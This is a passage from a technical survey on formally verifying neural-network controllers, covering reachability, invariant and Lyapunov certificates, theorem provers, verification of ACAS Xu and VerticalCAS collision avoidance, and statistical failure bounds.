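| immrax | Not verified | 33 seconds, 225 pieces |

CORA's developers also devised this form of training, which may help to explain why CORA had the largest reduction, 180-fold. But the other tools' times fell too. In Akinwande and colleagues' version of the benchmark, CLIPPER's time fell from 865 seconds to 106. The second controller is therefore easier to verify in general, not just with CORA.

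Shen and Chou's method shows how such training can work. DiffReach can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the size of the reachable sets, so training can minimise

ordinary loss + λ log(1 + V)

where V is the total width of the reachable sets over all steps and state variables, and λ sets how much that width matters. Reachable sets can be enormous early in training, so the procedure starts with one-step predictions and gradually lengthens the horizon. V includes both the true spread of the states and the verifier's over-approximation. Training can reduce it by making the controller steer nearby states closer together, or by making the network easier to bound. In tests on a quadrotor and a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, this produced much tighter sets with only a slight loss of performance.

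This changes the trade-off between depth and breadth, because the same amount of computation can now cover a larger starting set or a longer horizon. It is less clear how much such training reduces performance on harder tasks. The navigation benchmark compares only one pair of controllers. Shen and Chou's guarantees for learned models of a machine hold only to the extent that those models are accurate.

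### What limits the horizon

The number of decisions matters so much because the widening of the enclosure can compound. If the enclosure became 1% wider at each step, it would be 1.6 times its starting width after 50 steps and 145 times after 500. This is one reason why ten seconds of CartPole can be harder to trace than five seconds of quadrotor flight, even though CartPole has a third as many state variables.

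The same model shows the limits of splitting. Halving the width of every starting range gains about 70 steps if the enclosure grows by 1% per step, but only two if it grows by a factor of √2 per step, as the rotating box does. Halving every range produces 16 pieces with four state variables and 4,096 with 12. A representation that slows the growth therefore helps far more than extra pieces, at least over long horizons.

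Real enclosures behave worse than this model because their growth rate isn't constant. A wider set makes the bounds on the controller and the dynamics looser, which widens the next set even more. Shen and Chou measured this on a quadrotor with a neural controller by comparing the volume of the sets DiffReach computed with the volume that sampled runs covered. The median ratio was 1.9 at the original horizon, 3.9 at four times that length and 18.6 at five times. These ratios understate the problem because they exclude the 42% of runs in which the computed set became infinitely large. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the final ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%.

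Systems with many state variables can sometimes be traced accurately. DiffReach traced six linked quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, through 100 steps in 0.2 seconds. Its ranges for their positions were on average only 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled runs. This was possible because the storage for its linear expressions grows only with the square of the number of variables, and because the starting uncertainty was small. The horizon was also short, at two seconds of flight. Results were looser for a robot arm with 40 state variables, where the computed ranges for the hand's position were nearly twice as wide as the sampled ones. Using 512 pieces reduced this to about one and a half times.

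The enclosures stop growing if the controller draws states together faster than the over-approximation adds width. Once one enclosure fits inside an earlier one, the verifier doesn't need to trace the system any further.

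## How can a proof hold for all time?

Suppose a verifier traces a system step by step and finds that the enclosure for step 7 fits inside the enclosure for step 3. The states that follow step 7 then lie inside the enclosures that follow step 3, so from step 3 onwards the system never leaves the enclosures for steps 3 to 6. If no enclosure up to step 7 contains an unsafe state, the system is safe forever.

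A proof can also skip the tracing if someone proposes a set S that contains every allowed starting state and no unsafe state. The verifier then has to check that one step from every state in S ends in S. If so, S is invariant, and by induction the system stays safe at every later step, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the time horizon.

### From a growing range to a single check

Suppose that a system's state is a single number x, and that one step changes it to

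x' = 1.1x + u

Without control (u = 0), the state x grows by 10% per step. A neural network supplies u, which is always within 0.05 of −0.6x. The state starts between −1 and 1, and the specification requires it to stay in that range.

A verifier that treats x and u as independent gets a range of −1.1 to 1.1 for the first term and −0.65 to 0.65 for u, so it bounds the distance of x from zero by 1.75 after one step. Repeating the calculation gives bounds of 3.03 after two steps, 5.19 after three and about 216 after ten. These bounds are sound but too loose to prove anything useful.

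A slightly deeper argument keeps the link between x and u. If we write u = −0.6x + e, where e lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the step becomes x' = 0.5x + e, and therefore

|x'| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.05

If |x| is at most 1, |x'| is at most 0.55. The interval from −1 to 1 is therefore invariant, and a single check proves the specification for all time. The proof needs the bound on the network only for x between −1 and 1, because the state never leaves that interval.

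### Staying safe and settling at a target

An invariant set shows where the system can't go, but not where inside the set it ends up. To prove that the system also settles at a target, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step. A barrier certificate is a function h whose sign describes an invariant set. It is non-negative at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and the system can't move from a state where h is non-negative to one where h is negative.

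| Certificate | Conditions for a system that moves from x to g(x) | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant set S | Every start is in S; no unsafe state is in S; g(x) is in S for every x in S | The system never reaches an unsafe state |
| Barrier certificate h | h ≥ 0 at every start; h < 0 at every unsafe state; h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0, with α between 0 and 1 | The system never reaches an unsafe state |
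| Lyapunov function V | V = 0 at the target and V > 0 elsewhere; V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) throughout an invariant set, with κ between 0 and 1 | From anywhere in the set, the system settles at the target |

The number κ sets the minimum rate at which V decreases. With κ = 0.1, V loses at least a tenth of its value at each step, so after 50 steps it is at most about 0.5% of its starting value. For continuous motion, the condition limits the rate of change instead of comparing one step with the next. The rate of change of h must be at least −αh, so the limit on how fast h can fall tightens as the system nears the edge of the safe set, and h cannot fall at all once the system reaches the edge.

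In the example, h(x) = 1 − |x| is a barrier certificate for the range from −1 to 1. The function V(x) = |x| is almost a Lyapunov function, since it falls whenever |x| is above 0.1. Nearer to zero, the network's error can outweigh the pull towards the target, so the system settles into the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 but not necessarily at zero. Li and colleagues' tutorial on control gives a general rule for such disturbances. If V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + d, where d is the largest increase a disturbance can cause, the states with V ≤ ρ form an invariant set for any ρ ≥ d/κ. Here d/κ = 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, which matches the interval above.

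A system can settle exactly at its target only if the controller gives the right command there. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) guarantee this in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* by subtracting the network's output at the target. They found that two earlier methods had neglected this requirement. In one released controller, which pushes a mass along a line, the command at the target was 0.37 instead of 0. The mass would not have stayed there, so the claimed guarantee of convergence did not hold.

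### Tracing k steps

Sometimes a specification is true but the set of safe states isn't invariant. Suppose a car's steering acts one step late, so that the car's distance from the centre of the lane obeys a(t+2) = 0.5a(t). The specification is |a| ≤ 1. If we know only that the car is in its lane at step t, a(t+1) could even be 5, so ordinary induction fails.

But if the car is in its lane at two consecutive steps, its next position is half of the earlier one and therefore also in the lane. This is k-induction with k = 2. In general, the verifier proves two things:

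- From every allowed start, the first k states are safe.
- Any k consecutive safe states lead to another safe state.

The method checks more than one step at a time but does not trace a whole run. Each check is harder because the verifier has to join k copies of the network and the dynamics, but nobody has to find the smaller invariant set, which in this example requires both a(t) and a(t+1) to have magnitude at most 1.

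k-induction can fail for every k even when a system is safe. For example, the system x' = 1.1x with the single starting state x = 0 always satisfies the specification |x| ≤ 1 because it stays at zero. But for any k, a run that starts at a nonzero value close enough to zero stays in the range for k steps and later leaves it. The system never produces this run, but k-induction cannot exclude it without an extra condition such as x = 0, which already defines an invariant set.

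### Why the certified set may be too small

A certificate that covers all time shifts the difficulty to finding the set or function and verifying it over the entire set. This check gets harder with every added state variable. The set that passes may also be much smaller than the set of states from which the system is safe.

Part of that loss comes from the shape of the regions. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work on boxes, while the states with V below some threshold usually form a curved set. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box, then kept the largest such curved set that fitted inside. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* with a system of two variables that both shrink by 10% at each step. Every state in the square from −1 to 1 moves towards the centre, so the whole square is invariant. With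 V = x₁² + x₂², the earlier methods certify only the largest circle inside the square, which covers 79% of its area. The equivalent ball fills only 8% of a box with six variables and 0.03% of a box with 12.

Yang and colleagues instead check the following condition for every x in a box B:

(V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x' is in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ

Each state in the box must either move to a state in the box with a lower V or lie outside the set that the proof is meant to cover. The certified set can then extend to the edges of the box. The older condition also required V to fall at states outside this set, which may be impossible. For a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, a gradient search always found violations of the older condition during training. The box was large, and V may not fall at states from which the controller can't recover.

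### Training the controller and the certificate together

Finding V by hand is difficult for a neural controller, so researchers usually make V a second network, or a simpler function with adjustable weights, and train it with the controller. The most common method is counterexample-guided search:

1. Search for states at which the current controller and V break the conditions.
2. Add those states to the training data.
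3. Adjust the weights to remove the violations.
4. Repeat until the search finds no more, then run the verifier over the whole region.

Older versions ran a compute-intensive verifier in the first step. Yang and colleagues found that a gradient search, which takes less compute, is good enough to guide training, so the verifier only has to run after training ends.

Counterexample-guided search needs a good starting point. On a cart that balances a pole, Li and colleagues found that the search alone never produced a controller they could verify. Their two-stage method first trains V towards a function that rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the region from which the system settles. That region fills less than 1% of the box of training states, so random sampling would almost always miss it. They instead choose training states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and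 enlarge the box when runs that eventually settle leave it along the way. After this stage alone, every simulated run of the cart settled, but a gradient search still found violations and no controller passed verification. When they added counterexample-guided search as the second stage, all five training runs produced a verified controller.

A network can still be hard to verify after its counterexamples are removed, because V may fall everywhere by a margin too small for loose bounds to confirm. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on the verifier's bounds directly. They divide the region into boxes, compute an upper bound on the violation in each, and adjust the weights to lower those bounds. After each pass, they split the boxes that still fail. The final verification starts from these boxes, which are already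 smaller where the region is difficult to verify.

### What verifiers have proved

The table shows how long α,β-CROWN took to verify the trained controllers. In the rows marked "steps", the model moves in discrete jumps.

| System | State variables | Time in the model | What the verifier proved | Verification time | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and three similar systems | 2 | Continuous | Settles very near the target | 3–4 seconds | Li and colleagues |
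| Cart and pole | 4 | Continuous | Settles very near the target | 21 hours | Li and colleagues |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Continuous | Stays in a set | 58 hours | Li and colleagues |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Steps | Settles at the target | 1.1 hours | Yang and colleagues |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Steps | Settles at the target | 49 seconds | Shi and colleagues |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | Steps | Settles at the target | 8.9 hours | Yang and colleagues |
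| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | Steps | Settles at the target | 0.8 hours | Shi and colleagues |

The quadrotor with lidar receives only six distance readings, and another network estimates its state from them. The eight variables include the errors in that estimate.

Training on the verifier's bounds made verification faster and extended it to larger regions. For the quadrotor without lidar, Shi and colleagues certified a region 16 times as large, about 80 times as fast. With lidar, the region was 164 times as large and verification was 11 times as fast. The later tutorial by Li and colleagues reports only a fivefold speed-up for the planar quadrotor.

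Continuous time is harder partly because the condition multiplies the slope of V by the system's velocity, and linear bounds on products are loose. If p and q both lie between −1 and 1, the standard linear lower bounds on pq are p + q − 1 and −p − q − 1. At p = q = 0, both bounds equal −1, while the true product is 0. Li and colleagues still verified the two-variable systems far faster than dReal, an older solver for nonlinear equations, which took between two minutes and 11 hours. On the cart and pole, dReal returned no result.

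The method also avoids repeating the verification while searching for the largest set that passes. If the verifier finds a counterexample near the edge of the set, it shrinks the set to exclude that point and continues. The boxes already verified remain valid because shrinking the set adds no conditions for them to meet. The certified region for the cart and pole had a volume of 306 in the units of the system's state variables, compared with 0.93 for the best earlier method.

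For the six-variable quadrotor, the reported gain is about 150,000-fold, but this larger region was checked only by a gradient search, which found no violations. The proof in the table covers a thin shell where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. Since V falls throughout the shell, the quadrotor can't cross it outwards, but it might keep moving within the region the shell encloses and never settle. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, more than a million simulated runs all settled, yet longer gradient searches found states that violated the conditions. Its V therefore doesn't prove that the controller is stable, though it may well be.

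Such proofs are also easy to get wrong. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier verifier's code had skipped parts of the region when checking a six-variable aircraft. The corrected version failed on that aircraft.

### Joining network verifiers to theorem provers

A network verifier checks the condition on a single step, but someone still has to show that this condition implies safety for all time. Theorem provers can check that argument by breaking it into small logical steps and accepting only those that follow from fixed rules.

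In Vancomycert, the antibiotic system described earlier, Sirman and colleagues divide the proof between two programs. In their model of the body, a dose D raises the drug's concentration in the blood to a peak of mD, after which it falls. The constant m depends on how quickly the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. If c is the current concentration and f(c) the network's next dose, it is enough that

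c + m·f(c) ≤ safe limit

Suppose the patient absorbs the drug at a rate of 1 per hour, eliminates it at 0.1 per hour and has a distribution volume of 50 litres. The concentration from a dose then peaks after 2.6 hours, at about 0.0155 milligrams per litre for each milligram given. If the limit is 40 milligrams per litre and the blood already contains 30, the next dose may be at most about 646 milligrams.

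The exponentials in the model of the body are contained in m, so the condition is linear in the network's input and output. The verifier Marabou can therefore check it for a network with five inputs and 192 hidden ReLUs. The Vehicle language translates the same specification for Marabou and for the theorem prover Rocq, in which Sirman and colleagues carry out the induction over doses. The interval between doses must be at least as long as a dose takes to peak, so that earlier doses are already declining when the next one starts to act.

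The induction holds for any patient whose constants satisfy its assumptions, but Marabou must repeat its check for each set of constants. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. At the limit itself, even a tiny dose would break the condition, and the network's output is always slightly positive, so the proof treats any dose below a small threshold as zero.

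The theorem also has medical gaps. Its total concentration counts only the controller's doses, not any drug already in the blood at the start, though the same induction should cover that drug if its level is only declining. The model also assumes that patients absorb the drug from oral doses, but hospitals usually give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats infections, and meeting the safety limit does not show that it treats them, since a network that never gave a dose would also meet the limit.

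Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, start from the opposite direction, with a fast numerical tool whose results they want a theorem prover to confirm. The tool computes an invariant set as a zonotope, together with an envelope that lists the permitted commands for each state. The set and the envelope must satisfy three conditions:

- At the end of each control period, the system is back in the set.
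- Throughout the period, it stays among the safe states, although it may briefly leave the set.
- Every permitted command is within the machine's physical limits.

The guarantee holds for any controller that stays within the envelope. If a separate mechanism enforced the envelope, a neural network could choose any permitted command, and nobody would need to verify the network itself.

Hellwig and colleagues state the guarantee in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. If α is a program that may include differential equations, the formula [α]P means that P holds after every possible run of α. The program α* repeats α any number of times, so [α*]P is a statement about all time. The prover KeYmaera X reduces such formulas to simpler ones until only arithmetic remains. The next section describes a proof about aircraft collision avoidance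 that uses the same logic.

Part of the arithmetic is showing that one zonotope lies inside another. The prover's general procedure is too slow for this, so a numerical solver supplies a witness, a list of numbers that express the inner zonotope's generators in terms of the outer one's. In the one-variable example, the set after one step has the generator 0.55 and the invariant set has the generator 1. The witness is 0.55, because 1 × 0.55 = 0.55 and 0.55 is no greater than 1. Finding a witness requires a search, but KeYmaera X can check it with a few multiplications. The method leaves a small margin to absorb the solver's rounding errors.

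Hellwig and colleagues tried the pipeline on a point mass and a model of a jet engine, each with two state variables and no neural network. They proved the general rules in the logic, but for these examples they checked by eye on a plot that one set lay inside the other. The logical model of the point mass also has no disturbance term, although the numerical tool allowed for disturbances of up to 0.1 in each equation. A complete machine-checked proof would need to close both gaps.

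### Text of any length

A language model that reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time also runs for an unlimited number of steps. In a state-space model such as Mamba, each number h in the model's memory changes by the rule

h(t) = a(t)h(t−1) + u(t)

where a and u depend on the most recent inputs. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, worked out when plain intervals can bound this memory over any length of text. Intervals work if every number in the memory has its own separate update and its factor a is never negative and stays below 1. The controller example has this form once we link u to x. With a = 0.5 and an input between −0.05 and 0.05, the range settles at 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.1 on either side of zero, so the verifier can calculate the final range without reading an endless text.

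If the update rotates the memory instead, boxes are subject to the wrapping effect. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, the true distances shrink by 15% at each step while the box grows by 20%. Discs can follow the rotation, and for layers with fixed factors they overestimate the memory's spread by at most a factor of π/2. In older recurrent networks such as LSTMs, boxes can also grow while the true memory contracts.

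The certificates also apply only to certain kinds of text. They cover a document that comes after any number of copies of one passage, with separate word substitutions in each copy, or after any text made from a chosen set of tokens.

Training on short texts can hide the difficulty. In Mamba, a memory number with a factor close to 1 also takes in new information slowly. If a = 0.9999, it reaches only about 5% of its eventual range in 512 tokens. Training for robustness on texts of that length can therefore lower the measured error by slowing the memory, without changing the range over unlimited text. Xie and Alanwar added the bound for unlimited text to the training objective and also limited how long the memory could last.

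Xie and Alanwar tested this on two-layer models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. A simplified recurrent network called minGRU reached 83.7% accuracy, and 72% of reviews had a certificate that covered synonym substitutions and every number of copies of the passage. Mamba's accuracy fell below 78% in two of three training runs. Because of the limit on memory, neither model kept any detectable trace of a review once 4,096 more tokens had followed it. They could certify 86% of reviews for Mamba and 76% for minGRU when the preceding text was a single token repeated any number of times, but none when it could contain any of eight tokens.

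## What do aircraft collision-avoidance networks show about the different kinds of proof?

Researchers have tried single-decision proofs, closed-loop analysis and proofs for unlimited time on the same family of aircraft systems, so their results show what each kind of guarantee leaves out. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it reads the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no action), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

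The original design looks up each advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. Katz and colleagues describe a version with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores all five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

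These networks became a standard test because they had a real safety purpose, few inputs and a manageable size, but were still hard for general-purpose solvers to verify. Katz and colleagues tested five such solvers on eight simple questions about the networks, and none solved more than three within four hours. Reluplex solved all eight. The yearly competition still includes the networks nine years later.

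### Properties of a single advisory

Katz and colleagues then checked ten more realistic properties. Property 3 requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the aircraft, with both near top speed. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks in an average of 11 minutes each. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the tools that settled such problems typically took 1 to 28 seconds.

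Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is more than 55,947 feet away and much slower than the aircraft. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network on 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. In the 2025 results from Kaulen and colleagues, typical times range from about one second to just over a minute.

Newer computers explain part of the improvement, but better methods had already made a large difference by 2018. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, which computes bounds in terms of the inputs and splits the input region. A later tool, Neurify, tightened the bounds by replacing ReLUs with straight lines. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that property 5, which requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from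 the left, took 6.4 hours to check with Reluplex, 217 seconds with ReluVal and 21 seconds with Neurify.

The properties differ greatly in breadth. The region for property 3 fills about one part in 40 million of the networks' operating range, and the region for property 1 about one part in 5,000. Property 7 covers the whole range for one network and requires that it never advise a strong turn, because the aircraft are far apart in altitude. Reluplex timed out on this property. Ladner and colleagues' results list it as violated, so it could not have been proved.

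A network can violate a property without being faulty. Reluplex found that 35 networks broke property 2, under which "clear of conflict" must never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. But a violation of property 8 exposed a real difference between a network and the table, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

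A proof of these properties also doesn't mean that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Under property 3, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are less than a second from meeting. In that time, even a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet. The property also allows a turn in either direction. Proving it rules out one plainly wrong advisory but doesn't show whether earlier advisories should have prevented the situation.

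### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the whole system prevents collisions. They counted a collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Their assumptions favoured the system:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The aircraft's own speed is also constant, and it follows every advisory immediately and exactly.
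- The sensors make no errors.

Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. The analysis checks for collisions once a second.

Bak and Tran changed the system to round the state before a network reads it, rather than bounding the networks' outputs. Their coarsest version rounded positions to a grid of 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. All states in the same grid cell then receive the same advisory, so the network only has to be run once per cell, and its size and design hardly matter.

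They also searched backwards. A forward search would have to follow every possible encounter, most of which end harmlessly. The backward search starts from the collisions, which Bak and Tran divided into 1,267,200 sets by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and vertical motion. For each set, it repeats three steps:

1. Calculate exactly which states one second earlier could have led into the set under a given advisory.
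2. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those states, and keep only the states where they give that advisory.
3. Stop if no states are left, or if one of them lies outside the system's range. Otherwise, go back another second.

The rounded system is safe if every branch runs out of states, and it has a collision if any branch reaches a state outside the range. For a fixed turn rate, the motion over one second is linear in the chosen variables, so the first step needs no over-approximation and the computed sets don't swell as they do in many forward methods.

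A collision in the rounded system may not occur in the original. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each collision with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft stayed apart in the replay, Bak and Tran halved the grid spacing and searched again. They proved that this process eventually either shows that some rounded version is safe or finds a collision in the original system.

It usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, an intruder travelling at 1,100 feet per second approaches from behind an aircraft flying at 114 feet per second. The aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and if both kept their courses, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart. But when the intruder is 54,540 feet away, the network advises a right turn and keeps advising right turns. Fifty-four seconds later, the aircraft are 254 feet apart, which counts as a collision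 and would not have happened without the network's advice.

None of the ten properties covers any moment of this encounter. Eight of them require different speeds. Property 6 requires the aircraft to be flying in almost exactly opposite directions, and property 7 concerns a network that the system doesn't use here. More properties of the same kind might not have helped, because a gentle right turn is a reasonable advisory in many situations. The danger comes from repeating it for nearly a minute while the intruder catches up.

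Another collision, after 159 seconds, seems to have a different cause. Bak and Tran think it was probably a jump in the input for the intruder's direction. As the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, this input goes from −180 to 180 degrees, although the physical situation has barely changed. The advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one a few seconds before the collision.

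Random simulation can find some of these failures. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced 17 collisions on average. But in 150 million such encounters, no collision occurred with the aircraft's own speed above 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

Bak and Tran did prove safety for own speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the fastest range. The proof used a finer grid, took 32 minutes and covered every intruder speed. It applies only to the rounded system, so an operator who wanted to rely on it would have to install the rounding step too. At own speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system.

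### From a safe envelope to a one-step condition

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a proof that involves no neural network. As in Hellwig and colleagues' method, this proof uses differential dynamic logic to show that any controller stays safe forever if its commands stay within a permitted envelope. The proof also supplies an invariant set. A verifier then has to check only that the network's command is within the envelope for every state in this set. Teuber and colleagues proved that if the network passes this check, the guarantee of safety forever applies to it too.

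Their running example is a car that approaches another from behind. In a simplified version, let p be the gap between the cars, v the speed at which the gap is closing, B the strongest braking and T the time between decisions. The car can still avoid a crash if p is greater than v²/(2B), its braking distance. It may therefore accelerate at a rate a until the next decision if

p − vT − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B)

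The left side is the gap after T seconds, and the right side is the braking distance at the new speed. Suppose the gap is 30 metres, the closing speed is 10 metres per second, B is 5 metres per second squared and T is one second. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared leaves a gap of 19 metres and a braking distance of 14.4, so it is within the envelope. Accelerating at 4 is outside the envelope, because it leaves a gap of 18 metres and the car needs 19.6 to brake.

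Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot handle the squared terms in this one. Teuber and colleagues' tool replaces those terms with linear bounds and passes the resulting problems to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier reports a possible violation, the tool finds the surrounding region in which no ReLU switches between active and inactive. The network is a single linear function there, so a general solver can check the original condition exactly.

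They applied the method to VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It uses a different network for each previous advisory, and each network they tested had 270 ReLUs. The envelope came from an earlier proof about ACAS X. Their main analysis covers intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below the aircraft and between 6 and 40 seconds from a potential collision.

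| Previous advisory | Verdict | Unsafe regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | 0.35 hours |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | 0.28 hours |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 hours |
| Climb at 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 hours |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 hours |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 hours |
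| Strengthen descent to 2,500 or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 hours |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 hours |

In one of the unsafe cases, the network's instruction changes from climb to descend, which leads to a collision six seconds later. The tool maps every unsafe region within the analysed range rather than stopping at the first such case. One of the safe verdicts also needed the exact check, because straight-line bounds alone produced false alarms for the "do not climb" network.

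The two safe verdicts don't mean VerticalCAS is safe as a whole. The system switches networks whenever the advisory changes, and six of the eight networks can give an unsafe advisory. The analysis also ignores "clear of conflict", so it can't detect a network that wrongly gives no warning. When Teuber and colleagues searched some cases where the intruder was climbing or descending, they found failures even in the two networks that were safe for level flight.

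### Which acceleration does the pilot choose?

The ARCH-COMP competition for closed-loop verifiers uses a smaller version of VerticalCAS, with nine networks of 100 ReLUs each. In the specification Sasaki and colleagues describe, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending at exactly 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. After each of the next ten one-second steps, the two aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart in altitude.

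Most advisories leave the pilot some freedom. A pilot told to climb, for example, may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The specification covers every choice. With three options at each of ten steps, one starting state can lead to as many as 3^10, or 59,049, sequences of choices. The organisers allow tools that can't handle this efficiently to assume that the pilot always takes the middle option, or always takes the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder, which they call the worst case.

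CORA and CROWN-Reach ran both versions and agreed on every verdict, in less than half a second each.

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Always the middle option | Always the worst option |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Verified | Verified |
| 22.5 | Verified | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

The second row shows how much the rule matters. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and the network immediately tells the pilot to climb. With the middle acceleration, the aircraft stays at least 102.8 feet away at every one-second check. With the smallest, the separation is 110.5 feet after one second, 100.1 after two and 97.7 after three. The separation at three seconds violates the specification.

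With a fixed rule, each result covers only a pilot who always follows that rule, while the full specification covers every choice the pilot may make. A violation under either rule therefore also violates the full specification. This makes the specification false for three of the four descent rates, including one that passed with the middle option. The results leave the question open for 19.5 feet per second because the worst-case rule looks only one step ahead. A different early choice could change the network's later advisories and lead to a smaller separation in the end.

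The specification also differs from collision avoidance. The aircraft start 25 seconds from meeting horizontally, so the ten steps end 15 seconds before a collision could happen. A violation means the aircraft lose vertical separation early, but they may still regain it. A proof doesn't cover the moment they pass each other.

The table compares the guarantees. They concern three different sets of networks, so a proof in one row can't fill a gap in another.

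| Analysis | Inputs or starting states | Time | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 (Katz and colleagues) | Intruder straight ahead, 1,500–1,800 feet away, both aircraft near top speed | One decision | Rounding in Reluplex caused no errors | Proved for 42 networks |
| ACAS Xu, all speeds (Bak and Tran) | Any encounter that starts out of range | Whole encounter, checked every second | Straight-flying intruder, perfect sensors, exact turns | Collisions in the original system |
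| ACAS Xu, own speed of 1,000–1,200 feet per second (Bak and Tran) | Any encounter that starts out of range | Whole encounter, checked every second | As above, and the system rounds its inputs | Proved for the rounded system |
| VerticalCAS (Teuber and colleagues) | Level-flying intruder within 8,000 feet vertically, 6–40 seconds away | Unlimited | Start inside the invariant set, "clear of conflict" ignored | Two networks safe, six unsafe |
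| Smaller VerticalCAS, middle option (CORA and CROWN-Reach) | 129–133 feet above the intruder, four exact descent rates | Ten steps | Pilot always takes the middle option | Two rates verified, two violated |
| Smaller VerticalCAS, worst option (CORA and CROWN-Reach) | 129–133 feet above the intruder, four exact descent rates | Ten steps | Pilot always takes the option that brings the aircraft closer | One rate verified, three violated |

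## What is gained by accepting a small probability of failure?

One bad input is enough to make a specification of the form "for every input" false, so a verifier has to account for them all. A statistical guarantee asks for less. It fixes a probability distribution D over inputs and limits how often the network fails on inputs drawn from D. With ψ again standing for the condition on the output, the claim ∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x)) becomes

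Pr over x ∼ D of [ψ(f(x)) fails] ≤ ε, with confidence 1 − δ

ε is how often the network may fail, and δ is the probability that the test produced a false bound because its sample happened to contain unusually few failures.

### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose the network fails on a share p of inputs. A random input passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is greater than ln(1/δ)/n, this probability is below δ. An engineer who sees n passes and no failures can therefore conclude that

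p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n

and will reach a false conclusion with probability at most δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 6.9/10,000, or about 0.0007.

This derivation doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, so a network with 300 ReLUs and one with a billion parameters need the same 10,000 tests, though each test takes longer on the larger one. The argument has almost no depth, because it uses only the network's outputs, but D can range over the whole input space. Raising confidence by lowering δ from 0.001 to one in a million only doubles the number of tests, while a bound on the failure rate that is ten times lower requires ten times as many.

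If some tests fail, engineers can instead use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest failure rate at which so few failures would still be reasonably likely. Five failures in 10,000 tests give a bound of about 0.0016 at the same confidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) uses this bound to validate controllers, and requires the validation runs to be independent of the controller. Engineers who retrain a network on its failures need a fresh sample, because repeating the same tests no longer gives a guarantee.

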